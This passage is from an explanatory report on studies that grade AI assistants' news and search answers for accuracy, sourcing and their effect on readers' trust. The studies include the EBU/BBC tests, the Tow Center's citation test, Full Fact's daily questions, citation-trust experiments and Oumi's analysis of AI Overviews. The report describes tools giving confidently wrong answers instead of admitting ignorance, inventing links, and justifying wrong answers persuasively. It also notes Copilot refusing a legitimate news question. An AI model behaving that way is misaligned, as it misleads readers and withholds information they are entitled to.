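The test changed somewhat between the two rounds. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably hides some improvement. But the broadcasters had to set the questions further in advance the second time, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants handle worst. The overall fall is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it came from better models.

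The assistants also refused less often, declining 3% of the BBC's questions in the first round and 0.5% of all questions (17 of 3,113) in the larger study. The journalists didn't grade refusals, so declining a question didn't count against an assistant. The toolkit does list refusing legitimate news questions as a failure. One example is Copilot declining to tell the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest stories. But the journalists complained far more about assistants answering without enough information. A BBC grader wrote that Gemini fills gaps with explanation when a good journalist would say what isn't known.

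When the study came out in October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The following July, it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the October figures, which by then described products more than a year old.

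### The Tow Center's test of finding an article

An earlier test looked only at attribution. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, and two versions of xAI's Grok. All eight have since been replaced.

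When the tools couldn't identify the article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. The paid products gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Several tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citation.

These results are weak evidence of how often the tools gave false answers to ordinary questions. An assistant can use any accurate page to answer when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened, but if someone pastes in a sentence from the local newspaper and asks where it came from, the assistant has to find one particular article. Citing a copy on another site would support the same facts but deny the original publisher the credit and the visit. Some of the 20 publishers also blocked the tools' web crawlers, so for their articles "I can't find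 it" could be the best available response.

The researchers chose only excerpts that Google returned within its first three results, so the articles were easy to find. The test doesn't fairly compare chatbots with search engines, because the researchers left out every excerpt on which Google failed. It is best read as evidence from early 2025 that these tools guessed at sources when they should have declined to answer.

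### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact has tested more recent products in a series of reports. The first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in autumn 2026. Full Fact wants outside tests because it believes "AI companies should not be marking their own homework". For ten weeks, its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day. They graded the answers to 22 questions by hand against their own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

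The five criteria overlap with those of the broadcasters but divide the ground differently:

- *Factuality*: whether claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency*: whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, credits good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date.
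- *Consistency*: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- *Civic responsibility*: whether answers on matters important to democracy are balanced, avoid spreading misinformation and help people to take part.

Full Fact calls the results mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. Chatbots did worse in a trial earlier in 2026, making dozens of major errors in assessing false claims, but the tasks were different. In the new test, chatbots still presented old figures and policies as current, which matters when people want to know what they are entitled to. Several also gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. For example, England charges for prescriptions and Scotland doesn't, so an answer that gives the English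 charge without saying where it applies would be wrong for readers in Scotland. Chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one where a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Daily repetition is the most useful feature of the design. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in five, an auditor who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing a right one. The EBU and BBC could only suggest that answers vary like this. They report that ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT that it was mainly aimed at the European Union. They present this as an example of different users getting different facts, but the two assistants may just differ.

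Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is enough to show how consistent each one is on those subjects, but not how well it does on others. Full Fact has also published the questions and benchmark answers, which lets anyone dispute a grade but also lets companies correct those 22 answers without improving their chatbots' other answers. New questions in later reports would reduce that risk.

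Other groups give more weight to tone and balance. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, the Media and Journalism Research Center had experts in 15 countries assess eight chatbots for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. The same answers could do well on one group's criteria and poorly on another's, so any claim that an assistant "meets editorial standards" should specify which group's standards were used.

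### How far to trust the editors' grades

Graders who know which product they are judging may mark down one they already dislike. The EBU and BBC tried to prevent this by removing the assistants' names before the journalists saw the answers. This solves much of the problem, but a journalist familiar with the products could probably have recognized some of them anyway. For example, Copilot wrote the shortest answers, and Perplexity added long lists of links. For one question from NRK, Perplexity listed 19 links and used three of them in its answer.

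The broadcasters' interest in the outcome is harder to remove. They compete with assistants for audiences, and they used the report to ask for more control over their content and for attention from regulators. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI over copyright. The broadcasters' journalists also graded how assistants handled their own employers' work, sometimes by a very strict standard. For example, NOS objected to the phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because "positive" expresses a value, though many editors elsewhere would have accepted it.

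This probably had only a modest effect on the main results. The rules didn't penalize an assistant for using other publishers' sources. Project teams checked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which was more likely to remove complaints than to add them. The most subjective criteria also contributed the least to the results. Editorialization was a significant issue in only 6% of the answers that used a broadcaster's content. By contrast, anyone can confirm that an answer has no link. The BBC also published the improvement in its own results, even though it didn't help the case for regulation.

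Differences between graders are a bigger concern. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, though all of them asked the same 30 questions. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers, so if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, the results would usually have varied by chance only between about 35% and 55%. Some of the extra spread may be real, because assistants gave links more reliably in English than in other languages. The EBU and BBC accept that some of it probably comes from journalists applying the scale differently, despite shared briefings and examples. They don't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, so nobody can separate the two causes. The comparison between the four assistants is more reliable, because every broadcaster graded all of them.

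The study also has no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether 45% is worse than they would get from a news website, a search engine or a well-informed friend. The EBU and BBC reply that all news organizations make errors of this kind but have processes for admitting and correcting them, and that assistants should be just as accountable. That is a good argument for accountability, but it doesn't help readers decide where to look for an answer. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The most direct baseline would be to give journalists the same 30 questions and a few minutes for each, then mix their replies in with the assistants' before grading.

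## Grading answers by their effect on readers

Testing an answer on readers shows whether it misleads them, which an editor can only predict. Suppose two assistants each tell a visitor that the Port Ellery lighthouse is 41 metres tall, citing the misprinted brochure. The first shows the brochure's title, "Port Ellery Summer Fun Guide", beside the sentence. Its visitor doubts that such a guide is careful about measurements, looks for a better source and finds 31 metres. The second shows only a small citation number, and its visitor believes the wrong height. The two answers get the same marks for correctness, citation recall and citation precision, even though only the second misled its reader.

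People who favor grading answers by their effect on readers argue that what matters is whether readers come away believing true things and doubting false ones. Scoring the text alone cannot show this, because the outcome also depends on the layout, what readers already know and whether they check the answer. The case for grading whether cited sources support an answer also depends on readers opening those sources, and only observation can establish how many do.

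This approach still requires grading answers for accuracy, because researchers can't tell whether someone was right to believe an answer unless they know whether it was correct. Some of the best-known experiments on citations didn't vary the accuracy of the answers.

### Trust, checking and telling right from wrong

Most studies measure trust, usually by asking people to rate an answer on a scale. Ratings are easy to collect, but a higher rating is an improvement only if the answer deserves more trust. Other studies count how often people hover over a source or click on it. These counts show some effort to check the answer, but not what people learned from checking.

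The outcome closest to the argument is whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure is:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Discrimination is the share of right answers a reader accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept, so someone who accepts or rejects everything scores zero. Trust can rise while discrimination stays the same. If a new layout raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 80% and of wrong answers from 60% to 70%, people trust the assistant more but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

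### What citations do to trust

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 paid participants type in ten questions of their own in March 2024. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the researchers' software added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random pages from other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 10.

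Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations added 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and that random citations reduced that gain by 0.27 points.

The evidence is thin for the paper's best-known claim, that even random citations raise trust. The two estimates imply a gain of only about 0.13 points, which the paper doesn't test directly. A rough calculation from the published group sizes suggests that this gain could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

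The 0.27-point loss is doubtful too. A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until the participant moved the mouse over its numeral, and participants did this for only about 10% of the answers with citations. If the loss came only from those answers, seeing a random web address must have lowered their scores by about 2.7 points. Yet the answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, hardly less than answers with no citations. The experiment does show fairly well that people trust an answer somewhat more when it has a numeral after it, usually without checking which source the numeral cites.

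Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US participants. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point scale that combined accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The 785 people who saw links gave ratings 0.09 points higher than people who saw the same answers without links, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Highlighting text in which the model had low or mixed confidence lowered ratings by 0.16 points.

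Li and Aral also report that links raised trust whether or not they were valid. They tested this by replacing one link in each of seven of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Each person in the links group saw three of these altered answers. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and the data make a fall of much more than 0.05 unlikely. So one bad link doesn't undo the effect of the others. The experiment can't show whether links still raise trust when all of them are bad, which is what many people would take the claim that hallucinated links increase trust to mean.

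The supplement contains a more worrying case. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation wrongly included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation, whose title could have alerted careful readers to the problem. Li and Aral left this answer out of the test of bad links because it was already inaccurate, but they kept it in the main comparison. It was one of only three answers for which links significantly raised trust.

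### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Neither experiment was designed to compare right answers with wrong ones, so neither can show whether the extra trust helped or harmed people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024 they gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came alone, with three sources, with a paragraph of explanation, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations and Perplexity found the sources. Participants then gave their final answer to each question.

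| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The negative differences come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer.

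Even so, people who had sources accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their final answers than people without sources (5.4 compared with 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although most of those answers were wrong.

The best format also depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and people who saw only sources got 52.6% of questions right, while people who also saw an explanation got 51.5%. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone, 74% with both, and 90% by agreeing with every answer. Designs that make people suspicious will therefore tend to score better in a study that uses many wrong answers, as this one had to.

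The results on trust and reliance conflict less than they seem to. The sources that Kim and colleagues showed were all real and relevant, and most were accurate, so they could contradict Theta when it was wrong. In those cases, people reached the right answer 37% of the time when they clicked on at least one source, 24% when they had sources but didn't click, and 20% when they had no sources. People who click may also be more careful in general. A random or broken link looks much like a good one until someone opens it, but it gives readers nothing to correct an answer with. Sources can therefore make answers more persuasive to everyone while mainly improving the judgment of people who open them.

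### Labels for sources and confidence

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested labels on chatbot replies in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the data are from June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a reply about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The reply was either right or wrong. It came with source icons alone, one of three kinds of confidence label, source icons combined with cautious or confident wording, or none of these.

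The kind of label had little effect on trust, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. People trusted replies with source icons slightly more than replies with a percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations, and replies with a "high" or "low" confidence label slightly more, by 0.13. No kind of label changed trust significantly compared with having no label.

The experiment was too small for this result to settle whether the effect of links on trust can be reproduced. Judging from the published statistics, only about 500 people saw source icons alone and about 500 saw no label. Li and Aral, who collected nine ratings from each person, found an effect so small that groups of this size would usually miss it. The icons were also part of a screenshot and couldn't be clicked, so nobody could learn anything from them.

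In a study by Warren and colleagues, people could hardly tell right replies from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right replies at 3.78 and of wrong replies at 3.63, although one of the wrong replies advised watering a snake plant every day. Some people also saw a confidence label, which the researchers had assigned without regard to whether the reply was right. These people rated accuracy 0.15 points higher when the label was "high" than when it was "low", about the same as the difference between right and wrong replies.

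Once the participants learned whether the reply had been correct, the kind of label no longer affected their trust, while trust in right and wrong replies differed by almost two standard deviations. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a system by its accuracy, which is true of people who know how accurate it was. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a drug usually isn't told whether the answer was correct, so the small label effects that disappeared in the experiment could persist in ordinary use.

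### How often people check

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. In the same survey, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot had provided.

Observed rates of checking references are much lower. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 undergraduates use the mid-2025 versions of nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12%. The students were told to judge whether each answer was accurate, so people without that instruction would probably check even less. The students' satisfaction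 was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were poor.

Twelve students are too few to establish a precise rate, but larger studies also found that people often don't check sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a source in 26% of the tasks that offered any, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. Much of the checking was done by a small group, including 45 people who opened a source every time. Ding and colleagues found that people hovered over citations in only 10% of the answers that had them, although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

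The survey and the click counts measure different things, which explains part of the gap. Someone who verifies one answer a month can truthfully report checking some of the time. Readers who distrust the cited page may also search elsewhere, which counts of source clicks don't include. But counting a hover as a check is generous, because hovering may reveal only a web address.

Checking also takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, tasks took 2.1 minutes on average when people opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed would open a link, but not when in a rush. Skipping the check is reasonable for a question about a snake plant if the assistant is usually right, but it is harder to defend for a question about the dose of a drug.

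Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. People may have checked the answers they already doubted, which is how the researchers interpret the result. The finding therefore doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

### Layouts that make checking easier

If few people open sources, designers can try to put the evidence in front of them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people question a chatbot about a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. The chatbot ran on Perplexity's Sonar Pro model. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same details in one of four layouts:

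| Layout | Hovers on sources per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears when the mouse is over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| List always visible below the answer | 26.7 | under 1 |
| Sidebar with each source beside its citation | 24.0 | under 1 |

Always-visible sources drew about five times as many hovers, though part of the increase may come from the mouse passing over a larger area. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every layout, over a conversation of at least four questions, and were lowest with the pop-up cards. People may have learned enough from the preview, or felt that reading it counted as checking.

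Effects on what people believed are harder to interpret. People with the sidebar moved further toward agreeing with the policy they were reading about. They may have understood the evidence better, or the column of sources may have made the chatbot more persuasive. A question such as universal health care has no agreed answer that would show which explanation is right. He and Liu also report that visible sources made people feel they had learned less when there were few citations and more when there were many. By their figures, the effect changes from negative to positive at roughly 25 citations. The negative part of this estimate describes a layout with no citations, which participants are unlikely to have seen.

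In a second experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) asked 372 people to write an argumentative essay that cited at least four sources. As the number of citations in the chatbot's answers rose, essay-grading software gave higher marks for critical thinking to people with the sidebar than to people with the other layouts. Everyone had watched a video on how to use the sources and couldn't finish without citing some, so the result is most relevant to students and others who have to work with sources, not to someone who wants a quick fact.

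Another way to make checking easier is to show the relevant passage instead of a link to a whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 people, who judged details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

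| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% |

The three groups had similar overall accuracy, and the differences could be due to chance. But people with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors, and their overall score was similar only because they also accepted nearly all the correct details. The retrieved passages saved more than a quarter of the time without this problem, although people with passages rejected more correct details. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, the full text may still have been the safest, since three paragraphs can leave out something important.

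The test was unfavorable to explanations because Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, even a wrong one, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. A model that argued both sides, or only pointed to evidence, might do less damage. The researchers also dropped data from people who didn't open the supporting material, so the results describe how well people check answers once they have decided to.

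Explanations can help when they disclose an answer's weaknesses. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one of which had better sources or covered the topic more fully. Workers chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in 165 when notes about sourcing or coverage appeared beside the same answers. Some of the weaker answers carried an explicit note that they had no traceable origin, so a rise is unsurprising. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. A commercial assistant would also have to detect the weakness in its own answer and disclose it.

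### From users' complaints to eight measures

Experiments with readers are too slow for a developer to repeat for every new model. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster method in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They watched 21 expert users try AI search products on questions from their own fields and on debate questions. Participants complained that answers gave one side of an argument, sounded overconfident, cited pages that didn't contain the claim, or listed sources that the text never used. The researchers sorted the complaints into 16 limitations, wrote a design recommendation for each, and linked the recommendations to eight measures that software can calculate.

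*DeepTRACE* (2025), by largely the same team, applies the measures to newer search products and deep research systems. The software splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support the statement, as judged by a model. Most of the measures compare the two grids. The table applies them to the original Port Ellery answer, treating all four sentences as relevant and assuming that no page supports any sentence except the one it accompanies.

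| Measure | What it records | Port Ellery answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether a reply to a debate question gives only one side | Does not apply |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided reply is also very confident | Does not apply |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question | 4 of 4 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
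| Unsupported statements | Share of statements that no listed source supports | 2 of 4 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support the supported statements | 2 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 5 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links between sources and statements that the answer cites | 2 of 2 |

Citation accuracy is close to citation precision. The other measures detect problems that citation recall and precision miss, such as source lists padded with pages the answer doesn't need. In the 2025 results, citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across systems. Deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but they still often presented only one side of debate questions, and many of their statements were not supported by the sources they listed.

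The measures are based on readers' complaints, so they are more likely to matter than measures chosen for convenience. Yet *DeepTRACE* grades only text, and neither paper shows that people who read answers with better scores end up with more accurate beliefs. Expert users may also complain about faults that most people wouldn't notice, and readers can't complain about errors they believed. Researchers could test whether better scores help readers by changing one score at a time, for instance by removing unnecessary sources, and measuring whether readers get better at rejecting wrong answers.

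### Whether short experiments apply to daily use

Even if these results are accurate, they may not describe ordinary life. Most participants earned a few dollars for about 15 minutes' work on questions they hadn't chosen, and they had nothing to lose by believing a wrong answer. Many of the studies also relied on self-reported trust.

The setting affects how often people check sources. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their thinking while using ChatGPT, and the rate of clicking on sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but having a researcher present probably made people more careful. Novelty matters too, since people shown links in Li and Aral's experiment spent longer than other groups on the first three answers, but the difference then faded. Someone on their thousandth answer may look at links even less. But a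 person with a frightening diagnosis may read every source, and studies of paid volunteers reading about gun control can't measure that.

Self-reported trust is a useful but imperfect guide to whether people accept an AI's answers. Irons and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust in the AI also tended to accept more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But trust ratings don't distinguish between accepting more right answers and accepting more wrong ones.

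Because of these weaknesses, the click rates and exact effect sizes may be far from those in daily use. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to versions, so boredom and pay should have affected every group equally. AI explanations that defend wrong answers probably also make people miss errors when no researcher is paying them. Search companies could measure the size of this effect outside the laboratory by varying their own products, but Li and Aral think they are unlikely to publish the results.

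People who use an assistant daily also have time to learn from experience. If it is often wrong, they may stop trusting it however many links it shows, as the reveal in Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests, but only if they discover the errors. In the May 2025 survey, 81% of users reported getting inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month, a figure that reflects only the errors they noticed.

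## Whether true answers come with supporting sources

If true answers nearly always came with supporting sources, graders could score either truth or support, whichever was easier. The invented Port Ellery answer contains both kinds of mismatch. Its date for the lamp is true but isn't supported by the link, and the height it gives is false but is supported by the brochure. Researchers have to score truth and support on the same answers to find out how common such mismatches are, and few have done so.

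### Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA

In April 2026, The New York Times published an analysis of Google's AI Overviews that it had commissioned from Oumi, a start-up whose software helps people build their own AI models. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the method. Oumi took its queries from SimpleQA and processed each one like this:

1. An automated browser entered the question into Google, expanded the overview and took a screenshot. If no overview appeared, it tried again several times.
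2. Software turned the screenshot into text and downloaded the cited pages. Most links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage of a page, called a text fragment, which the software extracted.
3. GPT-5 compared the overview with the reference answer and judged whether it was correct.
4. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built to check claims against sources, judged whether the fragments supported each claim in the overview.

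People then checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand. In early 2026, when Gemini 3 powered the overviews, Oumi was able to assess 1,609 of them:

| | Every claim supported | At least one claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 (39%) | 842 (52%) | 1,472 (91%) |
| Incorrect | Not given | Not given | 137 (9%) |

Only 43% of the correct overviews had support for everything they stated. The equivalent figures for incorrect overviews are missing, but even if all 137 of them had an unsupported claim, 86% of the overviews with an unsupported claim would still have given the right answer. An unsupported claim is therefore poor evidence that an overview's answer is wrong.

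The fragments supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. This suggests a weak link between truth and support, but the wrong answers themselves could account for the whole difference. The overviews made 4,876 claims, or about three each, and in an incorrect overview one of those is usually the wrong answer, which a source will seldom support.

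### A right answer among other claims

Of the two judges, GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked every claim in the overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* repeats a Times example in which Google gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death. That overview counts as correct under Oumi's rules.

As with SourceCheckup's medical answers, each extra claim makes an overview more likely to fail on support, but not on correctness. If every claim independently had a 68% chance of being supported, only 31% of overviews with three claims would be fully supported. Checking support only for the claim that answers the question would be a fairer comparison and would probably bring the two scores closer together.

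HallOumi++ also checked claims against the linked fragments, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the same page. Oumi found no support for a third of claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used the content of the cited pages and found no support for 11.0% of 98,020 claims in March and April 2026. Checking fragments rather than page content may partly explain Oumi's higher figure, but the two studies also used different questions and judges.

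Oumi scored an overview only if all its citations pointed to fragments that the software could locate. The 1,609 overviews come from 37% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and the support rate for the remaining questions could be higher or lower.

### The fall in support from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3

The most quoted finding is that Google's answers became more accurate but harder to verify. The Times article, also available as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" in October 2025, when the overviews used Gemini 2, and 56% in February 2026. Search Engine Land and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeated these figures.

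Oumi's own page has the same two percentages, but with a different meaning. They come from 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds:

| Share of the 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

Each column adds to 100%, so 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, not of the correct ones. As shares of correct answers, they are about 42% (37/89) and 60% (56/94). The press reports therefore slightly understated the problem in both rounds, though the size of the increase is about the same. They also mentioned the 4,326 searches but not the 158, so readers would naturally assume the comparison was much larger than it was.

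The increase amounts to about 30 questions, which is too many to put down to chance. The gain in accuracy on the same questions is only about eight, which could be chance. (The better-known rise in accuracy, from 85% to 91%, doesn't come from this shared set.)

Full support may have become less common because the overviews grew longer, not because Gemini 3 supported its claims less well. If sources supported 75% of claims in both rounds but the typical overview grew from two claims to three, the share with full support would fall from 56% to 42%. That is close to the actual fall among correct answers, from 58% to 40%. Webb doesn't give the number of claims per overview for each model, so the published data can't rule this out. Either way, a reader of these 158 overviews was less likely to find everything confirmed in the linked passages.

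### Google's objections and Oumi's replies

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It gave Ortiz a fuller statement, reported in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

On the errors in SimpleQA, Webb reasonably replies that Gemini models' scores on the original test are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which could explain up to a third of the overviews that Oumi marked incorrect. But HallOumi++ doesn't use the reference answers, so errors in them don't affect its check of whether a source supports a claim.

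Google's point about unrepresentative questions is stronger. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid" in Ortiz's article but argued that outside tests are essential because companies have a conflict of interest.

Webb defends the use of AI judges by saying that all measurements have errors, that Oumi estimated them by hand, and that Google uses AI judges too. However, the hand check was very small. Oumi found no false positives in 25 accurate overviews, presumably meaning that the judge flagged no supported claims as unsupported. If the judge made this mistake in a share *r* of overviews, the chance of seeing none in 25 would be (1 − *r*)^25, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 11%. Even at that rate, no more than about half of the 1,609 overviews would have been both correct and fully supported, so the main finding would still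 hold.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's article offers readers free credits to try it. When the article appeared, Oumi hadn't released HallOumi++, so outsiders couldn't repeat the grading with the same model.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers need both the right rule and an authority for it, so legal research suits scoring truth and support together. Between March and May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial products that retrieve legal documents before answering (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They graded the answers by hand, first marking each as correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made an answer incorrect, so their truth score covers the whole answer, unlike Oumi's.

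They then graded the correct answers for what they call groundedness. For example, a statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. It is *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and *ungrounded* if it cites nothing. The main results combine these labels:

| Product | Correct and grounded | Refused, or correct but ungrounded | Incorrect, or correct but misgrounded |
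|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% |

The last column is what Magesh and colleagues call the hallucination rate. It combines false answers with true answers that cite the wrong source, so it can't show how common each kind is. They graded groundedness only for correct answers, so they have no count of false answers that a source supported.

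Their examples show that a cited source may or may not support a wrong answer. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided, so anyone who read the decision would find the mistake. In response to a trial question outside the main results, Lexis+ AI gave a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real, still valid case that described the old test. That answer might pass the "according to" test, but Magesh and colleagues would reject the citation because they also require a source to be good law.

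The researchers noticed a worse pattern in Westlaw's tool, which sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as overturned. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad sources also removes the citations that would show readers the rule came from an overturned case.

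These results are now old. LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the test, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

### Health questions and outdated facts

Two studies from October 2026 each scored a set of answers for both accuracy and support from sources, and they reached opposite results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. Google's AI Overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had citations, after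 a correction for the judge's errors. Overviews with better support were no more accurate than the others.

This is the most direct evidence that the two scores are separate, but it may exaggerate how separate they are. The physicians' lists cover points they expected to matter, while the support score covers whatever the overview stated, so the two scores often concern different sentences. Grading errors would also hide a modest relationship. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of Oumi's HallOumi, which agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support and the model didn't. If HallOumi++ also tends to miss support that people find, Oumi's figure of 39% is too low.

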